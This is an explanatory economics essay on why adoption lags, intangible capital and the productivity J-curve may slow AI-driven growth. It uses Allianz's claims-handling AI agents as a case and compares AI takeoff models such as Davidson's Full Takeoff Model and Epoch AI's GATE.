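# Intangible capital, organizational adjustment and the productivity J-curve as brakes on AI-driven growth

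## What an adoption lag is and why it matters for AI-driven growth

An adoption lag is the time between AI becoming able to do a task profitably and a firm using it for that task. Electricity and computers had such lags, raising productivity only after firms had rebuilt their processes, retrained people and built up assets that do not appear in their accounts. The length of the lag matters because several forecasts of very rapid AI-driven growth put it close to zero, counting a task as automated almost as soon as AI can do it. If firms need ten or twenty years instead, the economy over that period would be very different, even with the same progress in AI.

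### Four dates at one insurer

In July 2025 the Australian business of Allianz, a German insurer, launched Project Nemo, a set of seven AI agents (programs that plan and carry out several steps on their own) that handle claims for food spoiled in a power cut. When a customer files an online claim for 250 Australian dollars' worth of food, the agents check that the policy covers the loss, that bad weather hit the area and that nothing suggests fraud. They then work out the payout and write up the file. This takes less than five minutes, according to Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*. A person then decides on the payment. Claims that used to take four days or more now take a day or a few hours.

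A case like this involves four separate dates. The first is when AI becomes able to do the task. Nobody announces this date, but for matching a claim to a weather report it must be before July 2025. The second is when the firm buys or builds the tool. Allianz built Nemo in under 100 days, and in January 2026 it announced a wider partnership with the AI developer Anthropic. The third, perhaps much later, is when the firm reorganizes around the tool. It changes who does what, drops steps that existed only because people were slow, and retrains or dismisses staff. Some of this has begun at Allianz. Kahl (2026), in *Allianz Unit to Cut as Many as 1,800 Jobs in Push*, reported in July that its assistance and travel insurance subsidiary planned to cut as many as 1,800 jobs in a push to adopt AI. The fourth is when the gain shows in statistics, which requires many firms to have made similar changes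 across much of their business, since spoiled-food claims alone are too small to affect national figures.

Nemo is limited evidence that the lag is short, because the account comes from Allianz itself and the company deliberately restricted the project to one kind of claim, worth at most 500 Australian dollars. In Germany, Allianz processed 49.7 per cent of its pet insurance claims in 2025 without a person, according to its *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, while in Australia an employee still makes the payment decision. This difference probably reflects what Allianz is willing to let AI decide more than what AI can do.

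Most of the industry seems to have reached the second date but not the third. EIOPA's *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026), from the European Union's insurance regulator, covers 347 insurers in 25 countries. Nearly two-thirds use generative AI, but most are still at the proof-of-concept stage. Beinsure's *Why Insurers Are Still Struggling to Turn AI into Real Transformation* (2026), a trade-press article, describes AI investment that often remains tied to existing processes.

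### General-purpose technologies and the assets they need

Long lags are typical of general-purpose technologies. In 1995, the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg proposed three criteria for such a technology: it should spread to most sectors, keep improving and so keep getting cheaper for its users, and make it easier to invent new products and processes in the sectors that adopt it. Jovanovic and Rousseau later used these criteria to compare electricity with information technology.

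The last criterion explains much of the delay, because somebody has to make those further inventions. A model that can assess claims is worth little to an insurer until someone designs a claims process that uses it.

A worked-out process of this kind is intangible capital, a lasting productive asset without physical form. Carol Corrado, Charles Hulten and Daniel Sichel, who pioneered its measurement, count as investment any use of resources that reduces consumption now to increase it later. By that test, three months of staff time spent redesigning claims handling is an investment, just as a new office building is. Corrado, Hulten and Sichel's three broad categories, as listed by BBVA OpenMind, are computerized information, such as software and databases; innovative property, such as research and design; and economic competencies, which include brands, staff training and organization capital,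 meaning a firm's own knowledge of how to produce efficiently. Corrado, Haskel and colleagues (2022) observe in *Intangible Capital and Modern Economies* that these are the main capital assets of some modern firms.

The amounts are large. WIPO's *World Intangible Investment Highlights* (2026), from the UN agency for intellectual property, puts intangible investment in 29 economies at 12.8 per cent of their GDP in 2025, against 11.8 per cent for physical investment. The largest types, with WIPO's shares for 2023, are these:

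| Type of asset | What it might be at an insurer | Share of intangible investment | Do national accounts treat it as investment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organization capital | A redesigned claims process | Over 30% | No |
| Research and development | Work on a new fraud-detection method | Nearly 21% | Yes |
| Software and databases | Claims software, policy records | About 18% | Yes |
| Brands | A reputation for paying promptly | About 15% | No |
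| Design | The design of a new policy or app | 11% | No |

About 62 per cent of intangible investment, or roughly 8 per cent of GDP, is missing from official investment figures. These estimates are based largely on spending, with marketing budgets used to measure investment in brands, so they are a poor guide to how useful the resulting assets are. They do show that the biggest single item, organization capital, is missing from official statistics.

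WIPO expects a first wave of AI investment in chips, data centres and power plants, followed by a slower wave of reorganization. In 2026 it found that most of the money was still going into physical infrastructure, and that the deeper reorganization of work was at an early stage in most sectors outside technology. Allianz provides a very small-scale example of the second wave with Nemo, where it trains employees to challenge the AI's recommendations and compares its outputs with actual claim outcomes.

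### How a gain reaches the statistics

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. It can rise because workers have more equipment, because they are more skilled, or because the economy gets more out of the same equipment and skills. Total factor productivity (TFP) isolates the last of these. It is the output growth left over after the growth of measured labour and capital has been accounted for, and the method for finding it, growth accounting, comes down to one equation:

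output growth = (capital's share × capital growth) + (labour's share × labour growth) + TFP growth

The shares are the portions of income that go to capital and to labour. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports in *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026) that output in American private business outside farming grew 2.6 per cent in 2025, while capital grew 2.7 per cent and labour, adjusted for skills, 1.1 per cent. The bureau's figures imply a capital share of about three-eighths. Capital therefore contributed about 1.0 percentage point of output growth (0.375 × 2.7) and labour about 0.7 (0.625 × 1.1), which leaves 0.9 for TFP. The bureau, working from unrounded data, puts TFP growth at 0.8 per cent. Labour productivity rose faster, by 2.2 per cent, because it also includes the effect of more capital per hour and a more skilled workforce.

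TFP is a remainder, so it includes whatever statisticians fail to measure. Suppose 100 claims handlers settle 1,000 claims a day, and the insurer moves ten of them to redesigning the process. Settled claims fall to 900 a day while hours worked stay the same, so measured productivity drops by 10 per cent, although the firm is building something valuable. Once the new process works, output rises with no recorded asset to explain it, and measured productivity growth is overstated. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) named this fall and later rise after its shape. It is therefore impossible to tell from a weak productivity figure alone whether AI is of little use or firms are busy building what it needs.

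### Why the remaining tasks limit output

To work out how AI would affect growth, economists often model production as a set of tasks, some done by people and others by machines. Automation means switching a task from people to machines. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) formalize this idea in a model where either capital or labour can produce any task, and firms switch to capital once it is cheaper. The tasks are poor substitutes for one another (the elasticity of substitution between them is below one), so producing much more of one does little to make up for a shortage of another. Even with unlimited output of every task but one, total output stays finite. Jones and Tonetti call the tasks that limit output in this way weak links.

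Suppose a simplified claims office handles each claim in ten steps, each step takes an employee an hour, and employees can move to whichever steps remain after automation. If AI does one step instantly, a claim needs nine hours of work instead of ten, and output per hour rises by 11 per cent. Automating five steps doubles output per hour. Automating the ninth raises it from five to ten times its original level, so the largest gains come late. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, makes the same point about whole economies, where growth accelerates only once the vast majority of weak links are gone.

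The limit also applies to a single technology. Software makes up about 2 per cent of American GDP, so on this reasoning unlimited free software would make the country only about 2 per cent richer. At Allianz, AI agents spend less than five minutes on a claim that still takes hours to settle. An AI ten times as fast would save the customer less than four and a half minutes.

Jones and Tonetti estimate that American private business would have lost 87 per cent of its TFP growth up to 2023 if no more tasks had been automated after 1950. Their model projects that annual growth will reach only 2.5 per cent by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. They call these numbers preliminary, and they dated past automation by querying ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they describe as heroic.

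The model assumes no adoption lag, so firms switch to machines as soon as the costs are equal. Its growth is slow because machines cannot yet do some tasks cheaply enough. The historical data behind the model may include some past adoption delays, but the model does not treat delay as a separate cause of slow growth. Yet a task that people still do holds back output equally whether AI cannot do it or the firm has not yet handed it over. Adoption lags therefore keep weak links in place after AI has become able to remove them.

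### Two kinds of takeoff

AI forecasters usually call the passage from significant AI to transformative AI "takeoff". A capabilities takeoff is the period in which AI goes from being able to do a substantial share of tasks to being able to do nearly all of them. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) asks how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. An impact takeoff is the period in which AI's actual effect on the economy goes from significant to transformative. In his fuller *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson measures this by how long annual economic growth takes to rise from 5 to 20 per cent, and warns that his impact figures do not account for various possible delays.

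A long adoption lag delays an AI takeoff, but it makes the takeoff more gradual only if the lag is longer for later tasks than for earlier ones. Suppose, using invented dates, that AI becomes able to do a fifth of cognitive work in 2030 and nearly all of it in 2040. If firms always need ten years to put AI to use, they reach the same two levels in 2040 and 2050, so the takeoff starts later but still lasts ten years. If the lag grows from two years for the early tasks to fifteen for the late ones, the takeoff lasts 23 years, from 2032 to 2055. If the lag shrinks from ten years to two because more advanced AI is easier to adopt, the takeoff lasts two years, from 2040 to 2042.

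### The dispute

Many economists expect AI's effects on growth to build up over decades. The Conversable Economist blog post *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarizes the view of Jones, who accepts that AI capabilities have grown very fast and will continue to, but still predicts only a modest addition to growth in the medium term. Jones and Tonetti cite estimates of how much AI will add to annual TFP growth over the next decade, which range from less than 0.1 percentage points (Daron Acemoglu) to 0.7 (Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel). Economists who expect slow growth effects also argue that earlier general-purpose technologies required long periods of reorganization, and that an insurer adopting AI must likewise rearrange its procedures, staff and legal duties.

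Those who expect a fast transition think that a sufficiently general AI, unlike a power loom that can only weave, could take on one remaining task after another. They therefore expect that weak links could disappear much sooner than the historical record suggests. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones, forecasts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in Jones's fastest scenario. It attributes the gap to earlier automation and to different beliefs about how general AI will be. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) also attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously each camp takes bottlenecks.

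Another disagreement about adoption lags is how much of the adjustment AI can do itself. Much of the work of rebuilding a claims process is cognitive, such as reading the old procedures, writing software and testing the new process on past claims. AI that can do this work could shorten the lag for everything else, and firms designed around AI from the start might have little to rebuild. Other parts look harder to hand over. Someone has to answer for a wrongly refused claim, and staff whose jobs are changing have to cooperate. How much of the lag comes from each kind of work is an empirical question, and the answer may well differ between a spoiled-food claim and a disputed house fire.

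## How AI takeoff models handle the step from automatable to automated

Quantitative forecasts of an AI takeoff usually come from simulations that link AI spending, AI capabilities and economic output. Two such simulations are the Full Takeoff Model, which Davidson published in 2023, and *GATE* (2025), from the research institute Epoch AI. Neither includes a delay in automating tasks while firms reorganize. Both include other frictions, some of which are easy to mistake for an adoption lag.

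### Inside the Full Takeoff Model

The model advances in steps of simulated time and goes round the same loop at each one. It begins with effective compute, which is the amount of computation in the largest AI training run, adjusted for the quality of the algorithms:

effective compute = software quality × computation per dollar × dollars spent

If algorithms become twice as efficient and spending also doubles, effective compute quadruples.

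Effective compute then determines the share of cognitive tasks that AI can do. Davidson's best guess was that, with 2020 algorithms, training AI to do all of them would take 10³⁶ basic operations, and training it to do 20 per cent would take 10³². He thought this gap, a factor of 10,000, could plausibly be anything from ten to 100 million. The evidence for its size is thin. Comparisons of brain size suggest a factor of about 100, while the improvement from the language model GPT-2 to GPT-3 suggests about 100,000.

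Next, automation raises output as AI takes over the tasks it can do and the people who did them move to the rest. In a simplified version without machinery, automating a share *x* of tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − *x*), as in the ten-step claims office. With unlimited AI workers the multiple rises to 1/(1 − *x*)³, given Davidson's guess about how strongly the remaining human tasks hold back the others. Automating half of all tasks therefore multiplies output by between two and eight. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives three equations of this general kind, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research, so AI speeds up its own development as well as the economy.

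Finally, a larger economy can spend more on AI. In the model, investors also "wake up" once AI could readily automate 6 per cent of tasks. From then on, the share of the world's chips used in the largest training run triples each year until it reaches a cap. More spending, better chips and better software raise effective compute, and the loop starts again.

With Davidson's best-guess inputs but no automation, AI takes about 12 years to get from 20 to 100 per cent of tasks. Automation cuts this to about five years. He then ran 10,000 simulations with varying inputs. Among those that reached full automation by 2100, the median takeoff lasted 2.9 years, with 0.8 years at the 10th percentile and 12.5 at the 90th. These model results are from 2023, when Davidson described his probabilities as "massively in flux".

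### What "readily" includes

All of these results concern tasks that AI could *readily* automate. A task counts only if organizations could profitably do the necessary engineering and change their workflows, and could finish within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough computing power to replace everyone who does the task.

*Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson's longer account, excludes tasks that AI could do in principle but only after a lot of restructuring. Allianz took under 100 days to build Project Nemo, which checks claims for spoiled food, so that task would count. Suppose AI could also handle disputed house fires, but only after an insurer had spent three years reorganizing its records, legal checks and staff. That task would be excluded until better AI had cut the work to a year.

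The definition therefore accounts for adjustment only in deciding which tasks count as automatable. Once a task qualifies, the simulation assumes that AI performs it immediately, so the year allowed for changes adds no delay. The definition also doesn't require firms to make those changes a priority, and the European regulator's survey of insurers, most of them still at the proof-of-concept stage, suggests that many do not.

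Slow reorganization can also shorten the modelled takeoff by bringing its starting point closer to its end point. Automating part of a job is difficult because its tasks depend on one another. In a separate post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson notes that firms typically need decades to restructure their processes around partial automation. If firms are that slow, AI must be good enough to fit into their existing processes before it can readily automate even 20 per cent of tasks, and AI that good may not be far from automating everything.

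In a rough calculation that ignores AI automation, Davidson estimated that AI developers would need about eight years to cross a 10,000-fold gap in effective compute but only two or three years to cross a 100-fold gap. A short takeoff on this measure may therefore partly reflect how hard firms find it to change.

### Davidson's missing delays

Davidson states that the model includes no lag between developing AI and deploying it, and no delay while people whose tasks AI has taken over move to other work. The second omission matters most when AI takes over whole jobs, because a person who loses only some tasks can carry on with the rest.

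Both omissions inflate modeled economic growth. In the median results, five years before full automation, world output is doubling every 8.4 years, and one year before, it is doubling every 0.7 years. Davidson warns that the lack of deployment lags strongly suggests these growth rates are too high.

His numerical correction applies to capabilities. He lengthened takeoff by about 30 per cent, a figure he judged by eye, to allow for slow deployment in AI research, slow movement of workers and tasks the model omits, such as gathering data. He also added about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, in case AI improves in a sudden jump. The two changes roughly cancel out at the median, which stays at about three years, but the 90th percentile rises from 12.5 years to 20.

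Thirty per cent is small next to the decades that earlier technologies needed, but it applies only to AI capabilities, which depend on how quickly AI comes into use in AI research and chip production. Davidson expects short lags there because these industries do not deal with the public and so face fewer regulations and less distrust from customers. The model also limits how much adoption lags could delay capabilities. In the 12-year run AI automates nothing, so with the same inputs even a permanent failure to adopt AI would lengthen the capabilities takeoff only from about five years to twelve. The delay to output in the rest of the economy has no similar limit.

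Davidson's guess for actual use is much longer. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he expects the economy to take about ten years to go from deploying AI in 20 per cent of tasks to deploying it in more than 95 per cent, assuming that AI does what people intend. His reasons are the usual lags of new technologies, resistance from workers and organizations that AI would replace, and caution about handing over decisions. The ten-year figure is his judgement rather than a result of the simulation, and he says he is not confident about it.

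He also gives reasons why it could be shorter. Delays could shrink as AI improves, and the impact takeoff could then be faster than the capabilities takeoff. For example, AI companies might keep their best systems for their own research and release them only once they were superhuman. Superhuman AI might also persuade regulators, in good faith, to allow uses they had blocked. These mechanisms remove delays caused by AI developers and regulators, but they would not help an insurer that still had to redesign its claims process, unless AI could do much of the redesign.

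### GATE and its add-ons

GATE has a similar loop. Investment pays for chips, data centres and research, which raise effective compute. AI can then do more tasks, and more "digital workers" are available for the tasks it already does. The extra output pays for further investment. A hypothetical planner decides how much to invest at each point to maximize the value of people's consumption over time. GATE also includes adjustment costs for adding compute or other physical capital, so building very quickly is expensive.

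Growth takes off early all the same. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that with the default settings world growth may exceed 20 per cent a year when AI has automated only 30 per cent of tasks. They considered the default results far too aggressive to be plausible, including growth of 23 per cent in 2027, and the GATE team added three optional frictions:

- **Research spillovers.** AI developers do not capture all the benefits of their discoveries, so they invest less.
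- **Investor uncertainty.** Investors do not know how far automation can go. In the published test there is a 50 per cent chance that it can reach at most 30 per cent of tasks.
- **Immobile labour.** Displaced workers never move to the remaining tasks. By default they move without any difficulty.

With all three switched on, world growth still reaches 12 per cent a year when AI has automated 40 per cent of tasks. That matches East Asia's highest growth rates in the twentieth century. Growth passes 30 per cent around full automation.

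This is useful evidence against the idea that any plausible friction would keep growth near its present rate. It is of little use for judging the effect of slow adoption, because none of the add-ons delays a firm's use of AI. In the immobile-labour add-on, for example, a displaced claims handler never finds other work, but AI is already handling the claims. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge the criticism that GATE does not model how technology spreads through the economy. They also define "full automation" as the point at which AI can do every task, which may come before it actually does them all.

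One of GATE's results suggests that the model omits something important. It put the optimal level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, or 24 per cent of world output. Adding research spillovers and investor uncertainty reduced this only to about 15 per cent, still far above actual investment. Potlogea and Ho conclude instead that actual investment may be too low, though they could not identify the main reason for the gap. One possibility they raise is that investors may expect regulation to hold back adoption. Slow reorganization would have the same effect, since an investor who expected customers to take ten years to make full use of AI would have less reason to build so many data centres now.

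The exact figures deserve little weight. In its documentation, Epoch AI describes them as forecasts conditional on the chosen assumptions and recommends the model mainly for studying broad patterns.

### Installing capital and reorganizing a firm

Since GATE has adjustment costs, it might seem to cover the cost of reorganizing firms. It covers something else. In a common textbook version, the cost of adding capital rises with the square of the amount added:

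adjustment cost = (*φ* / 2) × (new capital)² / existing capital

The number *φ* determines how much extra it costs to build quickly. If *φ* is 2 and the economy has 100 data centres, adding ten in a year costs the equivalent of one data centre on top of the purchase price. Adding 20 costs the equivalent of four, so a planner spreads construction over several years.

The adjustment cost falls on whoever builds these data centres and ends once the machines are running. An insurer that rents AI from one of them then has its own work to do, such as deciding which claims need a person, rewriting procedures, training staff and running the old and new processes side by side. It would have to do this even if construction were free and instant. The amount of work also depends little on the amount of hardware, since a small AI system can require a major change in how a department operates.

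A shortage of data centres limits how much AI the economy can run, while a shortage of reorganized firms limits how much use the economy gets from the AI it already has. GATE's capital consists of compute and other physical assets, so the model omits both the staff time diverted from current work to redesign a claims process, for example, and the resulting asset, which later raises output.

The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the GATE paper for Epoch AI, called it an impressive achievement and recommended publication, but considered its assumptions about adjustment costs controversial. He asked for a clearer explanation of why the model uses its formula for capital. His larger concern is that GATE fixes the degree to which human work and AI complement each other, although this could change as AI improves. For example, AI that begins by doing routine work for experienced staff might later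 supervise or replace them. Golub thinks many of GATE's qualitative predictions could be fragile if this relationship changes.

His point implies, though he does not discuss it, that a firm may have to reorganize more than once if the best division of work between people and AI keeps changing. An insurer might first have AI prepare files for human assessors, then reorganize again so that assessors handle only appeals. A model with a single adjustment cost when the firm first adopts AI would omit the cost of the second change, even if its estimate for the first were correct.

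Golub also notes that GATE solves only for the planner's choices. The planner can direct investment across the whole economy, whereas actual adoption depends on decisions by many separate firms.

### Takeoff models of 2026

The best-known newer forecasts focus on AI research. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, uses only eight parameters. Its median forecast is that AI will do more than 99 per cent of AI research and development by late 2032 if computing power and algorithms keep improving at current rates. Most of its simulations show research output 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. These forecasts do not cover when an insurer or a hospital would put the results to use.

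The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a more detailed model with 33 parameters. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one forecaster's median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and a later update moved the group's timelines slightly earlier again. The milestone compares the value of AI with the value of human engineers within AI companies, which already use AI heavily and have an unusually strong incentive to reorganize around it. The model simulates progress in AI software and does not track adoption by the rest of the economy.

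Leaving out adoption lags is easier to defend in these forecasts than in a GDP forecast, given Davidson's reasons for expecting short lags inside AI research. The omission becomes a problem when a reader treats a date for automated research as a date for an automated economy.

Some economic models add frictions after AI becomes capable. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, by Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), displaced workers have to search for jobs in other occupations. Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, assumes a 15-year takeoff in the richest economies, during which annual growth rises from 2 to 18 per cent. He reasons that AI research and software-intensive industries could change within a few years, and allows roughly another decade for regulation, organizational change and building factories and power supplies.

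In Latham-Proença's formula, growth at 40 per cent automation would be about 6 per cent, half of GATE's 12. He assumes the path between the starting and final growth rates, so the lower figure is not independent evidence that growth will be slower. He holds the 15 years "loosely" and shows results for values from 5 to 30. The model also has no separate parameter for organizational change, so it cannot show how much shorter the takeoff would be if firms reorganized immediately. In his underlying theory, firms automate a task once a machine becomes cheaper than a person. He notes that this condition covers only profitability, while observed lags also reflect installation, reorganization and how intensively firms use what they have bought.

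An explicit reorganization lag is easy to add to a model. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026), an economic model of how firms choose between AI that assists a team and AI that works unattended, lets each firm reorganize only at random dates, which arrive at a rate *ρ*. The average wait is therefore 1/*ρ* years. If every firm wants to switch to unattended AI, the share still waiting after *t* years is *e*^(−*ρt*). With an illustrative average wait of ten years, 39 per cent of firms would have switched after five years, 63 per cent after ten and 90 per cent only after 23. Firms would keep switching even if AI stopped improving.

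The formula summarizes delay without explaining it. Its single rate covers firms that lack trained staff, firms waiting for a cheaper model and firms whose managers disagree. A takeoff model could already include such a rate, but its forecast would be only as reliable as the evidence for that rate. Researchers therefore need to measure the delays before they can calculate how much different lags would lengthen a takeoff.

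| Model | What it forecasts | Cost or delay in adding capital | Delay while firms reorganize | Delay while workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's Full Takeoff Model | AI capabilities and world output | A delay between chip research and chip production | None, but tasks needing over a year of changes do not count | None |
| *GATE* | AI capabilities and world output | Adjustment costs on compute and other physical capital | None | None by default; an add-on stops displaced workers from moving at all |
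| METR's 2026 model | Automation of AI research | Takes the growth of computing power as given | Outside its scope | Outside its scope |
| AI Futures Project's model | Automation of AI software research | Allows for slower growth in computing power | Outside its scope | Outside its scope |
| Latham-Proença's model | Growth in rich and poorer economies | Part of a single 15-year takeoff | Part of the same 15 years | None |

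## How the productivity J-curve works

A takeoff model that included reorganization would need to estimate what reorganization costs and how long it takes. A slump in national productivity figures after a new technology arrives might show how much effort firms are putting into adapting to it. The productivity J-curve is a theory of that slump, in which measured productivity first falls short of its true level and later overshoots it. Because it is mainly a theory about errors in the figures, it is more informative about the cost of reorganizing than about the time it takes.

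### A hidden investment at an insurer

In the earlier example, an insurer moves ten of its 100 claims handlers to redesigning its claims process. We can assume the redesign takes a year, after which all 100 go back to settling claims, and the new process lets them settle slightly more claims than before.

| | Handlers settling claims | Handlers redesigning | Claims settled per day | Recorded productivity, against the start |
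|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | 1,000 | – |
| During the redesign | 90 | 10 | 900 | 10% lower |
| Afterwards | 100 | 0 | 1,020 | 2% higher |

During the redesign, the insurer settles 900 claims a day and also builds a new process. Brynjolfsson and colleagues value such an asset at its cost, which here is the 100 claims a day the insurer gave up for a year, because a firm keeps investing until another dollar spent brings in only a dollar of future benefit. By that measure, total output has not fallen. The 20 extra claims a day that follow are the return on the process, as rent is the return on a building. The insurer has more capital but uses it no more efficiently than before, so its true TFP is the same in all three rows.

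Official accounts miss the process both when the insurer builds it and when the insurer uses it, so they show productivity falling by 10 per cent and then rising by 13 per cent. A real AI project would probably also raise productivity, but the example leaves out that gain so that every change in the last column is a measurement error.

### The formula

Economists usually treat output as the result of capital, labour and TFP. Brynjolfsson and colleagues add investment, which reduces output. The more new capital a firm is installing, the less it produces for its customers, and this adjustment cost grows faster than the amount installed.

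A firm that buys a computer therefore pays for it twice, once to the supplier and once in the output it gives up while making the computer useful. It will buy the computer only if the machine, once installed and working, is worth at least the sum of the two. The accounts record only the payment to the supplier. From this Brynjolfsson and colleagues derive the error in measured TFP growth:

true TFP growth − measured TFP growth = sum over capital types of (*λ*/*z* − 1) × (*zI*/*Y*) × (growth of *I* − growth of *K*)

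- *z* is the purchase price of one unit of a type of capital, such as a computer.
- *λ* (lambda) is what that unit is worth to the firm once it is installed and working.
- *I* is the number of units that firms buy in a year, so *zI* is their recorded investment.
- *Y* is recorded output, which makes *zI*/*Y* the share of output that goes to this type of investment.
- *K* is the stock of capital.

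The first bracket is the hidden spending that accompanies each recorded dollar. If *λ*/*z* is 3, computers bought for one dollar are worth three dollars once installed, and two of those dollars do not appear in the accounts. Multiplying the first bracket by the second gives hidden investment as a share of recorded output.

The third bracket combines two errors that push measured productivity growth in opposite directions. Leaving hidden investment out of output understates output growth by the hidden share times the growth of that investment. Leaving the finished assets out of inputs understates input growth by the same share times the growth of those assets. The share is the same because all output is somebody's income, so extra output that does not go to workers must go to the owners of capital. The net error is therefore the share times the difference between the two growth rates.

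Suppose that firms spend 2 per cent of output on AI software and that *λ*/*z* is 3. Hidden investment is then (3 − 1) × 2 per cent, or 4 per cent of output. Early on, AI investment grows by 30 per cent a year and AI capital by 10 per cent, so measured TFP growth is too low by 0.04 × 0.20, or 0.8 percentage points. If true growth is 1.5 per cent, measured growth is 0.7 per cent. Some years later, investment grows by only 5 per cent a year and capital by 15 per cent. Measured growth is now too high by 0.04 × 0.10, or 0.4 percentage points, which puts it at 1.9 per cent. Once investment and capital grow at the same rate, the error disappears, however large the hidden assets are.

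These errors accumulate in the level of TFP. After five years of the early phase, the official level would be about 4 per cent too low, and closing the gap would take ten years of the later phase.

That calculation holds investment at 2 per cent of output, but its share would rise if investment grew by 30 per cent a year. With output growing by 3 per cent a year, the share would pass 5 per cent after four years, and the same difference in growth rates would then cause TFP growth to be understated by 2 points a year. The error is therefore likely to be small when a technology first appears, even if firms are already reorganizing intensively around it, and to peak some years later.

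### Inferring hidden assets from share prices

Nobody records *λ* directly, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer it from the stock market. They assume that investors know roughly what a firm's trained staff and working processes will earn, even though its balance sheet omits them. In their model, a firm's market value is the sum of its assets, each counted at its installed worth *λ*. If firms with an extra dollar of some asset are typically worth an extra three dollars, then *λ*/*z* is 3 for that asset.

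Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied this method to research and development (R&D), using data on American listed companies from 1961 to 2017. In the 2018 version of the paper, an extra dollar of ordinary recorded assets was associated with $1.02 of market value, about what one would expect if no unrecorded intangible assets accompanied them. An extra dollar of accumulated R&D was associated with $2.89. The R&D figure fell to $2.05 when they also accounted for accumulated spending on sales and administration, the accounting category that contains much of the cost of training and reorganization. Part of the apparent premium on R&D therefore reflected heavy sales and administrative spending by the same firms.

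They had no similar company-level data for computer hardware and software, so they assumed that each recorded dollar of these assets had a market value of ten dollars, a little below an earlier estimate of about twelve dollars for computer capital.

### The size of the American error

With these multipliers, American TFP was 11.3 per cent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 per cent above it at the end of 2017, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues report in the final version of their study. About three-quarters of the gap comes from software and most of the rest from hardware. Brynjolfsson and colleagues gave a breakdown for 2016 in slides that Syverson presented in 2022:

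| Type of capital | Market value per recorded dollar | True TFP level above the official level | Recent effect on measured growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D | About $2 to $3, estimated | Close to zero | Almost none |
| Computer hardware | $10, assumed | 3.7% | Overstated |
| Software | $10, assumed | 12.4% | Probably still understated |

R&D comes with large hidden assets but causes very little error in measured productivity, because firms have increased their R&D steadily for decades, which keeps the third bracket of the formula close to zero. Hardware seemed to have reached the later part of the J-curve, where old investments raise output and new investment has slowed, but software had not clearly done so.

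Hidden investment does not explain the slowdown in American productivity growth since 2004. It could do so only if it had caused official figures to understate growth by more after 2004 than before. Official TFP growth fell from about 1.6 per cent a year in 1995–2004 to 0.4 per cent in 2005–2017. The gap between corrected and official TFP widened from 11.3 to 15.9 per cent over those last 13 years, which adds only about 0.3 points a year to the later figure. Most of the slowdown would therefore remain even if the earlier figure had been exactly right. But the earlier figure was probably too low by more than 0.3 points, since much of the 11.3 per cent built up from the 1990s onwards. The slides therefore show a slightly larger slowdown after the correction than before it.

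The slides give only a rough calculation for AI. Australian firms were expected to invest 1.9 billion Australian dollars in AI in 2022. If each dollar came with five dollars of hidden investment, Australia's true output was about 0.4 per cent higher than recorded. That gap is meaningful, but it would reduce measured growth only while it was rising, and hidden investment that stayed at 0.4 per cent of output would have no further effect on growth.

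### Five countries compared

If new technology always required heavy hidden investment, other rich countries should show a similar error. *The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective* (Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues, 2026) tested this with listed firms in France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States from 2006 to 2020, and included organization capital as well as software and R&D.

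The error was large only in the United States. Official statistics there understated annual TFP growth by up to 1.4 percentage points because of software, and by 1.6 points in 2019 because of all three assets together. The error from software stayed below 0.4 points for most of the period in Germany and the United Kingdom, and was roughly flat in France and Japan. The error from organization capital in the United Kingdom comes closest to a complete J, since the statistics understated growth by up to 0.8 points and then began to overstate it after 2018.

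Bounfour and colleagues suggest that European and Japanese firms buy software that American firms have paid to develop, and that their managers avoid expensive reorganization. They also think the American result fits the recent rise in the country's labour productivity growth, from 1.5 per cent a year in the previous business cycle to 2.1 per cent since late 2019. The theory predicts a rebound, but their estimates end in 2020, with the American error still close to its peak, and do not show the overshoot. Many other things also changed after 2019.

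The study also has less data on individual firms than its results suggest. Few companies report their software assets, so the study gives each firm its industry's average ratio of software to total assets. It then uses a survey of Japanese firms to add an allowance for software subscriptions in all five countries. The data therefore largely omit differences between firms in the same industry, which ought to be the best evidence of what software is worth.

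### Monopoly power and optimism

Share prices reflect more than trained staff and good processes. Suppose an insurer has recorded assets of $1 billion and a market value of $3 billion. The other $2 billion could come from a claims process that rivals would need years to copy, but it could equally come from profits due to weak competition or from investors' enthusiasm about AI. The method counts all of it as hidden capital as long as it tends to accompany the recorded asset. The risk of miscounting is serious with software, because companies that dominate online markets usually own a lot of it.

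Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates depend on markets pricing shares efficiently, but some of their results help address this concern. The market values each dollar of ordinary assets at close to a dollar, whereas one would expect these assets to be overvalued too if investors were simply too optimistic about companies in general. The R&D premium also survives when they compare firms only with others in the same industry and year, which removes the effect of a boom in one sector. It falls from $2.89 to $2.36 when they compare each firm with itself over time, which removes the effect of any lasting monopoly advantage.

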